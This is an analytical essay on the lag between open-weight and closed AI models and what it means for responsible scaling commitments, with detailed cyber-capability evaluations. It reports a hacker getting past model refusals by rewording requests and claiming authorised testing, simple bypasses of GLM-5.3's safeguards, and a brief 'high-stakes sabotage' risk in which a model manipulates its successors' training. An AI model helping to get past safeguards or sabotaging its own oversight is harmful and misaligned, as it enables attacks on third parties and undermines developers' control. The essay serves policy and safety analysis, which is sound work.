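# How the lag between open and closed AI models changes what responsible scaling commitments can achieve

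## Open-weight models and the promise to pause

Scaling commitments are published promises by AI developers to add safeguards as their models grow more capable, and to pause if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, and other leading companies followed. Each promise binds only the company that makes it. Other developers, several of them Chinese, publish models that anyone can download. These models reach similar abilities some months after the leading companies' models, and users can remove their safeguards.

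Two models from 2026 show the difficulty. On April 7 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to release the model generally because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that the model found within a few weeks with almost no human steering, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of the video software FFmpeg that automated testing tools had hit five million times. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), supports the claim that the model is more capable than earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-step attacks.

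Anthropic chose a restricted release, in which a developer gives a model to selected users, usually defenders, before or instead of the public. It gave access to eleven partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other groups that build or maintain critical software, so that they could look for flaws in their own systems. Anthropic expected the defenders' advantage to be temporary and warned that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", perhaps to actors with no commitment to deploying them safely.

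On August 14 the Chinese company Z.ai announced a model named GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would delay the download for two weeks because this model, too, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. The files have been on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, since August 28, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). A month later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that the models Anthropic had warned of "have now arrived".

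Fasano and colleagues published that judgement through Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, and the test scores are more mixed than the judgement suggests. On CyberGym, a test of finding and confirming flaws in source code, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% in Z.ai's own testing, slightly above the 83.8% of Claude Mythos 5, a later model in Anthropic's Mythos line. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack on hardened software, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. GLM-5.3 therefore finds flaws about as well as the best closed models but exploits them less well, though that may be enough for many attacks. In October, researchers at the institute Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The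 model turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

### Open and closed weights

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs its tasks well. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them. Running a model also requires code to combine the weights with the user's text, but comparatively little, so anyone who has the weights can run the model or train it further. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers or those of a hosting partner, and users can only send it text and receive text back through the developer's services, without access to the weights.

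Few people own a machine that can run the largest open-weight models, but a company can rent one, and so can a criminal group with some money. KIberblick puts the minimum for GLM-5.3 at 217 gigabytes and calls the hardware hurdle brutal.

Because every request to a closed model passes through the developer's systems, the developer has several places to step in. In a plan from October 2024, which Anthropic (2026) still keeps on its policy page, the company set out four layers of protection against misuse:

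- Access controls decide who gets which version of the model. Vetted partners with a good reason can have looser safeguards.
- Classifiers, which are separate models that score text for danger, read the user's request and the answer as the model produces it, and can cut the answer off.
- Slower and more thorough monitors go over the exchanges afterwards.
- A response team patches any new jailbreak, meaning a way of phrasing requests that gets round the safeguards.

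The developer can also close a user's account or withdraw the model. It can give some users more access than others. In October 2026, Anthropic opened three tiers of access for security professionals, with fewer blocks on cyber work for those who qualify.

These layers do not stop all misuse. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, describes a not very skilled hacker who used two closed models, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to break into at least 14 companies. The hacker told the models that the work was an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past each refusal with milder wording. Requests for help with an authorised test and with a crime can look identical, so better filters will solve only part of this problem. The closed developer can still act once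 it learns of such a case.

Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 safeguards. Baptista and Chen, reporting for Reuters, list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring normally run as separate programs alongside a model, so a person who downloads the weights can leave them out. Trained refusals are part of the weights, but a modest amount of further training, or fine-tuning, can remove them. Fine-tuning is often unnecessary. In simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

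This difference comes only partly from the weights being downloadable, and it also depends on how much effort a developer puts into safeguards. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, around the time its weights were due for release. CAISI (2026), the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reported that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. Moonshot could have put stronger filters on its own service, but it could not have made them hold after the release, because once the weights are public "no lab can enforce a guardrail", as The Next Web put it in *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

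Developers also cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them, because copies sit on machines they do not control and a corrected version does not replace the old one. This matters more because a model can become more dangerous after release, as people find better ways to prompt it, fine-tune it and connect it to other software. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) treats six months of such improvements as reason enough to reassess an existing model. If the new tests turn out badly, an open developer can only warn people, because it cannot tighten the filters on the model or take it down as a closed developer can.

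Publishing weights still has benefits. Users can adapt the model to their needs and collaborate on it more easily, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai objected to Anthropic's handling of Mythos, arguing that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools and should not depend on a few closed companies for them. That is a fair point against restricted release. Project Glasswing included money and a route to access for open-source maintainers, but Anthropic decided who got in.

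### Thresholds, safeguards and delay

In a scaling commitment, a developer promises to pause if a model can do a certain dangerous thing and the required protections are not in place. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced this scheme in 2023. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, in force from May 2025 to February 2026, describes it in unusual detail.

The "if" is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability that the developer fixes in advance. The "then" is a set of required safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level has a deployment standard for how people use the model and a security standard for protecting the weights from theft. In May 2025 the policy placed all of Anthropic's existing models at ASL-2.

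The most important threshold for biological weapons is called CBRN-3, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model crosses it when it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. Anthropic drew the line there because this ability could greatly increase the number of people able to cause this sort of damage, and because it saw no clear reason to expect defences to improve to match.

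Testing starts when a model is notably more capable than the last one the company examined in full. The policy defines this as a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with gains from better algorithms, or as six months' worth of better fine-tuning and prompting. The testers work on versions of the model without its trained refusals, because a real attacker might remove them. If the company cannot show that the model is well short of the threshold, it must act as though the model had crossed it.

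A model that crosses the CBRN-3 threshold must meet both ASL-3 standards, one for deployment and one for security. For the deployment standard, Anthropic has to show that people with realistic resources who try to break the safeguards are highly unlikely to consistently extract information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". The standard is therefore about marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. An open-weight model with the same knowledge counts as one of those available tools. For the security standard, the company has to protect the weights against criminals, terrorists, corporate spies and most of its own staff, but not against a state that targets it specifically.

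If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic could first use stopgaps that give the same assurance, such as blocking answers on a subject or sending those questions to a weaker model. If that failed, it would withdraw the model from use, or delete the weights if security was the problem. It would also pause the training of any model of equal or greater capability until the ASL-3 security standard was in place. A gap in the deployment standard alone would not stop training. "Pause" can therefore mean a delay in training, in internal use or in release, and promising one does not commit a company to the others. Anthropic expected to need the harsher steps rarely, and what companies have visibly done so far fits that expectation. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that new models would meaningfully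 help novices develop biological weapons. The companies added safeguards and released the models.

Anthropic wrote in a footnote to the deployment standard that it may be "difficult or impossible" for a model to pass these tests if its weights are released, because fine-tuning can easily strip out safeguards. A developer that adopted the standard as written would probably have to keep any model beyond CBRN-3 closed.

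Anthropic chose to hold back Mythos Preview; no threshold of this kind forced it to. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy listed cyber operations only as a subject for continuing study, partly because the same skills also serve defenders, and mentioned phased release as one possible response. Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the references to cyber operations, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. A revision that took effect five days before the Mythos announcement made clear that the company remains free to pause development even where the policy does not require it. Even if a written threshold had forced the delay, the same difficulty would have arisen once GLM-5.3 was available for download.

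Frameworks like Anthropic's spread quickly after 2023. Williams and Freund count 11 companies that adopted one after Anthropic, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 that published or updated one in 2025. Legislators drew on these frameworks for California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require large developers to publish one, and for the European Union's AI Act. But Anthropic dropped its original commitment to pause in version 3.0 of its policy, arguing that some promises make sense only if other companies match them. It kept its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons.

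### Four kinds of risk

The commitments address several dangers, and a downloadable rival model does not affect them all in the same way. The Mythos case concerns misuse by customers. The deployment standard exists to stop users from getting help with an attack or a weapon. Refusals help to do this until an open-weight model is good enough for the task, when a determined user can turn to that model instead.

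Theft of weights is a related danger because a thief who copies a closed model can run it without the developer's filters. Guarding the weights against ordinary criminals is highly valuable while the closed model is well ahead of open ones, but less so once those criminals can download an equivalent model for free.

Version 3.0 added a category of harm caused by the model itself, "high-stakes sabotage", in which a model with wide access to sensitive systems manipulates the training or deployment of its successors. In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on this risk for Claude Opus 4.6. The danger arises inside the company that runs the model. A rival's downloadable model does not cause it, and precautions against it still serve a purpose when such a model exists, although other people may later run an equally capable model with no precautions.

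The fourth danger is AI that speeds up AI research. In 2025 Anthropic set one threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress. Its current policy has a single threshold, the point at which AI doubles the rate of progress in AI capabilities. The lag between leaders and followers can be taken as given for the other three risks, but this one could change it. A company that continues past the threshold could widen its lead, while one that pauses may lose the lead it hoped would give it time.

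Some observers think the spread of open weights has already made it impossible to keep dangerous models from bad actors. Uren calls this "an unwinnable battle" and argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a Mythos-level model on their desk. But before attackers had a comparable model, users of Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, by Fasano and colleagues' count. That count comes from the company that ran the programme, and finding a flaw is only the first step towards repairing it. Still, holding a model back may reduce the harm its abilities do when they spread, even if it cannot stop them from spreading.

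The frontier is the highest capability that any model has reached at a given date. A company may keep its best model to itself, so any measurement of the frontier needs a rule on whether unreleased models count. The open-closed lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model reaching it. How much harm a pause prevents depends on how much time this lag leaves. If the lag is only months, how much risk can a scaling commitment still remove, and how does that change as the lag grows or shrinks?

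## What the lag measures and how long it is

Estimates from 2026 put the lag in general capability at between about two and ten months. Some of that spread reflects disagreement about how good open-weight models are, but much of it arises because people use "lag" to mean several different quantities.

### Time and score

The lag is a length of time, and it varies with the level of capability. A score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on a single day.

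The same lag in months corresponds to a larger gap in capability when the frontier is moving faster. Epoch AI combines models' results on many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, into a single capability score called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It calculates that the frontier used to rise by about 6 ECI points a year, but has risen by 14 a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared (models that work through a problem at length before they answer). A four-month lag therefore corresponds to 2 points at the old pace and almost 5 at the new one.

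The lag can also grow while the score gap stays the same. Epoch's table gives Moonshot's open Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, a score of 157.3. OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score on 5 March, 133 days earlier, and the leading closed model in July, Claude Fable 5, scored about 5 points higher than Kimi K3. On 1 September, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) still put the gap at five points, but by then 180 days had gone by since GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's score.

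### Where the clock starts and stops

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives two figures for the lag of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model in early December 2026. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag was 93 days. Both figures are correct, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next strong open release shortens it. If Moonshot's next model arrived 90 days after this one and was also 64 days behind, the lag would grow from 64 to 154 days between the two releases and average 109. The average lag over all days is therefore longer than the average over release days.

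Developers need the lag at release to estimate how long a new capability will stay out of open-weight models, while the other figure measures how dated the best downloadable model is today.

Even the lag at release is usually the shortest of several possible figures, because analysts quote it for the highest level the new model reached. Before Kimi K3, the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which scored 152.0 on the ECI. Kimi K3 scored 157.3, so its release made every level between those scores available in an open-weight model at once. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached 153 in November 2025, 240 days before Kimi K3. The lag therefore ranged from four and a half months at 157.3 to eight months at 153.

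The starting date matters more for scaling commitments. Published estimates normally measure the lag from a closed model's public release, since nobody outside the company can test the model before then. Suppose a developer's model gains a capability at month 0, the developer releases it at month 3, and an open-weight model matches it at month 4. The published lag is one month, but the developer had the capability for four months before anyone could download a model with it. If the developer had released the model at month 1, the published lag would have been three months, even though the followers worked at the same speed. So when closed developers grow more cautious and hold models back for longer, the published lag shrinks, and a reader can easily mistake that for open developers catching up.

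Measuring the lag from a model's public release can leave out several months. Epoch AI's table lists OpenAI's o3 as announced on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, almost four months later. The first open-weight model to score higher on the ECI was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, a little over nine months after o3's release and thirteen after its announcement. OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcement and release, however. Counting only publicly released models also leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners.

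The end date of the lag can also depend on whether it is set by a model's announcement or by the release of its weights. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 two weeks before the weights were available. For misuse by people who strip out safeguards, the relevant date is when the weights became available.

The gap between Chinese and American models differs from the gap between open and closed ones, because some Chinese models are closed and some American models are open. Epoch AI calculates that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Meta's Llama models were among the best open models in 2023 and 2024, but by December 2026 Chinese open models had overtaken American ones. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, about three months further back than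 China's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### How Epoch AI arrives at four months

No single benchmark can follow the lag for long. Most models get almost nothing right when a hard test is new, and within a year or so the best ones get nearly everything right. In both situations the test cannot tell good models from better ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, joined many tests into one scale with a method that examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model has a capability C. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope a, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. The expected score is

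score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the first and 25% on the second, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 points of extra capability on the benchmark with the shallower slope and about 13 on the steeper one.

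Epoch AI fits all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best explain the recorded scores. Two models with no tests in common can still be compared through other models that took tests from both sets. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 tests, which yield scores for 264 models. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of the length of task a model could complete, at least when the index began.

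Epoch calculated the lag by first finding the best open-weight model available on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it then found the most recent date when the closed frontier was not significantly better than that model, counted the days between the two dates, and averaged the results. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch redrew the benchmark results at random many times and refitted the index to each draw. An open-weight model counted as having caught up with a past closed leader if it beat that leader in at least 5% of the draws.

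The average lag was four months, and the average score gap over the same days was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. At 14 points a year, 8 points is about seven months of progress rather than four. The matching rule explains most of the difference, because an open-weight model can count as level while it is probably still a few points short. When Epoch required the open-weight model's best estimate to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The four-month figure is therefore the time until the tests cannot confidently distinguish an open-weight model from the earlier closed one, which may be a close enough match for questions about danger.

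In October 2025 Epoch AI had reported a lag of three months. The underlying calculation gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3, and a score gap of 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14. It covered the whole period since January 2023 and averaged over levels of capability, whereas the later four-month estimate averaged over days. The apparent growth from three months to four is therefore well within the uncertainty. The lag also varied widely around the average. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in the summer of 2024 Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, and for a few weeks there was no measurable lag. Older claims that open models are a year or more behind fit the GPT-4 period, but no recent estimate of general capability supports them.

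### Other ways of measuring

Raschka's method is simpler. He counts back from the day an open-weight model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model matched or beat its score. For scores, he used the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The company's *AI Trends* describes the index as an item response estimate, so the index belongs to the same statistical family as the ECI but uses the company's own tests. By this measure, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 130, Kimi K3 95 and Amazon's Ergo 175. Raschka allows no margin for uncertainty in the scores.

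An analyst can also measure the lag without a combined score, by setting thresholds on each benchmark, say at every five percentage points. The lag at each threshold is the time between the first closed model crossing it and the first open-weight model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview, released on 12 September 2024, was the first model to cross several thresholds. DeepSeek R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, so each counts as a lag of 4.3 months. Applied in 2026 to 17 benchmarks and about 110 crossings, this method gives a current lag of roughly four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions. The method requires considerable judgement because few benchmarks have results for every important model. If the model that would have crossed a threshold first was never tested, the analyst has to notice this and discard the threshold.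 The first model to cross a threshold is also likely to have scored well partly by luck, which favours whichever side had more models tested.

Mozilla measured capability by the length of the tasks a model can do. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, which was about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla fitted trends to METR's data, in what it calls a simplified reproduction, and found that open models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. Closed models doubled their task length every 5.5 months, so the lag is 0.8 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.74 (2^0.8). On this estimate, when the best closed model can do a 12-hour task half the time, the best open-weight model can do a task of about seven hours half the time.

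*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, argues that joining benchmark results from different eras may itself be a mistake, because people design each benchmark to separate the models of its own day and developers then train towards it until it stops being informative. *A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a statistical reason to agree. A test whose questions are all about equally hard is sensitive only to models near that level. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, few of them help measure models at any one level, so the result is noisy.

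Cloutier and colleagues therefore split the history into three eras, which they call early scaling, reasoning and agentic (models that carry out long tasks with tools). They chose a set of benchmarks for each era and ran most of the tests themselves, using the software and hardware of the time to serve the open-weight models. They found that the gap moves in cycles. A closed developer pulls ahead with an advance, then others work out how it was done, partly through distillation, and catch up. The time open-weight models took to catch up with the first closed model of an era halved from each era to the next.

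The account of cycles is convincing and fits the swings in Epoch's data. The halving is less well supported, because three eras provide only two comparisons and the researchers chose the models and tests partly by taste. It also describes only how long open-weight models take to match the first closed model of an era. By the time they do, closed developers have usually released better models, so catch-up can get faster while the distance to the current frontier stays the same.

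### How far the choice of test matters

Different methods give the most clearly conflicting results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) looked back through scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which is weighted towards today's hard tests, and found the model 2.2 months behind. CAISI (2026) tested it in five domains, fitted its own item response model, and estimated that it was about eight months behind.

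A third set of figures comes from Epoch's September 2026 table, using the same method of looking back to the first closed model with a higher score. These lags are in months, measured at release.

| Open-weight model | Release | ECI, strict match | Artificial Analysis indexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 1.1 | 2.3 (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 3.5 | 9.8 (yaroslavvb) |
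| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 1.1 | 4.3 (Raschka) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 8.5 | 2.2 (yaroslavvb) |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 6.9 | 3.4 (yaroslavvb) |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 4.4 | 3.1 (Raschka) |

Whether open models have gained or lost ground since 2024 depends on whose tests one trusts. On the ECI, the three older open models were closer to the frontier than the three recent ones. On the Artificial Analysis indexes, the longest lag is an old one, and the recent lags are all short.

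Coding probably explains part of this. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, compared 18 separate measures from Artificial Analysis and found that the lag on its coding index had fallen from 15 months to one or two, while the lag on most of the others had grown moderately. An index that gives coding more weight will therefore show open models catching up faster. Mozilla also found in September 2026 that results varied by task. Kimi K3 led a ranking for building websites and was nearly level with GPT-5.6 Sol on work in a computer terminal, but it was well behind Claude Fable 5 on professional knowledge work.

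Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes one number can describe a model's capability, "which is of course not the case". In their data, Anthropic's models did better on a coding test than their overall scores predicted and worse on a test with images, while some of Google's showed the reverse. The single number is good enough for comparing models overall, but a developer needs tests of a particular danger to apply a capability threshold for it.

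### Errors that lengthen or shorten the lag

Developers can train on material that resembles a public test, and the scores then overstate what the model can do elsewhere. Epoch AI notes evidence that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks than closed models do, plausibly because open-weight developers work harder at the public ones. The lag is four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, which is consistent with this. Epoch also found a lag of about seven months on a small test it built from 60 photographs of half-assembled IKEA furniture, again longer than the lag on public tests.

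Private tests also have a bias. To keep the questions from the developer, testers often run an open-weight model through an outside hosting company, where a faulty set-up can lower its score without anyone noticing. Such faults may explain some of the extra lag on private tests.

Incomplete testing usually makes open-weight models look worse. Epoch requires at least four benchmark results before it scores a model, and new open-weight models often lack them. In October 2025 Epoch warned that the current gap probably looked too large for this reason, and its later data confirmed this. The best open-weight model with a score at the time was a version of DeepSeek R1 from May 2025, which now scores 142.0. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B Thinking, which had been available since July but had no score at the time, now scores 144.8.

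Small errors in a score can cause large errors in the lag because the frontier moves in steps. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and no closed model did clearly better until November. DeepSeek V4 Pro's score of 149.2 is just below GPT-5's, so a strict match puts it 8.5 months behind. At 151.2, the top of the score's 90% interval, the lag would be 5.2 months. Epoch's 5% rule is meant to address this problem.

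Scores also change after they are published, because Epoch refits the whole index as new results arrive. Between its May and September 2026 tables, GPT-5.5 Pro rose from 159.4 to 161.7 and Kimi K2.6 fell from 151.6 to 151.0. The gap between them grew by about 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the recent pace, though neither model had changed.

Another error comes from levels that no open-weight model has reached yet. Statisticians call such cases censored, because the wait has begun but not ended and only its minimum length is known. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.6 on 5 March 2026, and no open-weight model had matched it by 13 August, the date of the last release listed. The lag at that level was therefore at least 161 days. An average that leaves out unfinished cases, as Epoch's October 2025 calculation did, tends to be too short, because the levels that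 take longest to match are the most likely to be missing. Counting back from the present, day by day, avoids this omission but measures only past lags. A developer considering a pause needs to know how long today's frontier will stay out of reach of open-weight models, and no one can measure that until the wait is over.

### Drawing a line to zero

In June 2026 Dborin compared open and closed models on 18 measures and found that the average lag had stayed almost perfectly flat, at just under five months, for the whole period. When he plotted only the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024. He fitted a straight line to that trend, which reached zero on 3 December 2026, but he offered the date only half seriously because of the flat average.

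Raschka published his calculation on the day of the forecast. The best open-weight model was then 93 days behind on another index from the same company, up from 64 days at its release a month earlier, so the flat line was the more accurate prediction.

A straight line fits this kind of data badly. The lag rises and falls with each release, so the slope depends heavily on where the line begins. In yaroslavvb's version of the same index, the lag peaked near ten months at the end of 2024, and any line that starts close to a peak will slope downwards. A straight line also doesn't account for why the lag shrank. If most of the narrowing came from coding, it was bound to slow once the coding lag was down to a month or two.

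Mozilla's figures can lead to the same mistake. Open-weight models doubled their task length every 3.9 months and closed models every 5.5. Open models would make up the gap of 0.8 doublings in about eleven months only if both trends continued unchanged, even through whatever advance starts the next of SemiAnalysis's cycles.

### What holds under every method

All these methods place the best open-weight model months behind the best released closed model in 2026. Estimates based on public tests and generous matching range from two to four months, while those based on strict matching, private questions or CAISI's tests range from six to ten. The longer estimates are probably more accurate for unfamiliar work, because open-weight models do worse on material their developers have not seen, but the shorter ones may be right for coding.

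A closed developer has a capability before it releases the model, so its actual lead is longer than any of these figures by the length of that delay. A company that has just found a dangerous ability in an unreleased model can therefore expect somewhat more time than the published lag before an open-weight model matches it, but it has no good reason to expect years. It also cannot assume that the lag is shrinking or growing, because the tests show different trends.

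## The lag in cyber and biological capabilities

A capability threshold concerns one ability, so a developer deciding whether to pause needs to know how far open models lag in that ability. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Neither condition depends on skill at mathematics or writing reports. An open-weight model could therefore be a year behind on average and still cross this threshold soon after the leading closed model, or be close on average and take much longer.

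The two lags differ in practice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released on 16 June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, and about level in cyber with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. It was therefore about six months behind overall and about four months behind in cyber, though these estimates come from one agency's tests and one statistical method.

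Open weights also change how a developer should read a test score. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that the relevant capability is the most a well-resourced outsider could get from the model by fine-tuning it, which may be more than the model can do on release day. On this view, an open-weight model crosses a threshold at a lower tested score than a closed one. The lag in dangerous capability is then shorter than the test scores suggest, by however long the extra training takes.

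### What AISI measured

AISI has tested the cyber abilities of leading models since 2023, but it first published an analysis of the lag in July 2026. That analysis, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which were both candidates for the most cyber-capable open-weight model when they came out. AISI tested them on short tasks and then on attacks against simulated networks.

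Each of the 70 short tasks, which AISI calls narrow tasks, needs a particular skill, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, working out what a compiled program does, or breaking weak cryptography. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need. Eighteen need a technical background but little knowledge of security, 25 need one to three years in the field, 19 need three to ten years, and eight need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) per attempt.

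At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the simulated networks, a model has to sustain a long attack by itself. The one AISI describes in most detail, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled, and on average got as far as Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months before GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when it was new.

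AISI sums up these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from the 6 to 10 months it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new estimate fits GLM-5.2, but DeepSeek V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the frontier on the network. The evidence that the lag has shrunk comes mainly from the narrow tasks, where both models were four or five months behind. On the network, GLM-5.2's lag of nearly seven months is still within the earlier range of 6 to 10 months.

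AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than tasks. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan. The networks have no defenders, security software or penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that gets through one might still fail against a well-run company. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated their capabilities. The models' refusals hardly affected the results.

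The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At advertised prices, a full-length network run cost roughly $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On narrow tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. An attacker could make about 70 network runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help on tasks the model sometimes solves, but not on a network where every run stalls at the same place.

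### Why the cyber estimates differ

CAISI's match with Opus 4.6 agrees with AISI's results on narrow tasks, although CAISI used a different method. It fitted a simpler statistical model from the same family as Epoch AI's. CAISI's version has no separate slope for each benchmark, so the chance of success depends only on the difference between an AI model's capability and the task's difficulty. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. CAISI fitted the cyber scale separately from the general one.

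The cyber scale depends heavily on two public tests. ExploitBench scores how powerful an attack a model can build from each of 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. CTF-Archive contains 285 difficult puzzles from a hacking-practice site. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview, both from April 2026. On CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 scored 39.3%, compared with 70.5% for GPT-5.5 and 65.6% for Mythos Preview.

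Because these tests are public, GLM-5.2's developers could have prepared for them, and the true lag in cyber could be longer than four months. CAISI found signs of this in software engineering. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding tests, but on CAISI's private test it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. This is less of a concern for cyber, since AISI found the same match with a different set of tasks.

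*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security firm Irregular, also places the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but finds it less reliable. GLM-5.2 solved none of the long scenarios in one suite, though it often completed the scouting or an early stage of the attack before failing. In another suite, which sets open-ended research goals, it made relevant partial progress but finished none of the tasks. As on AISI's network, GLM-5.2 showed most of the individual skills of a closed model four months older but was worse at combining them into a complete attack.

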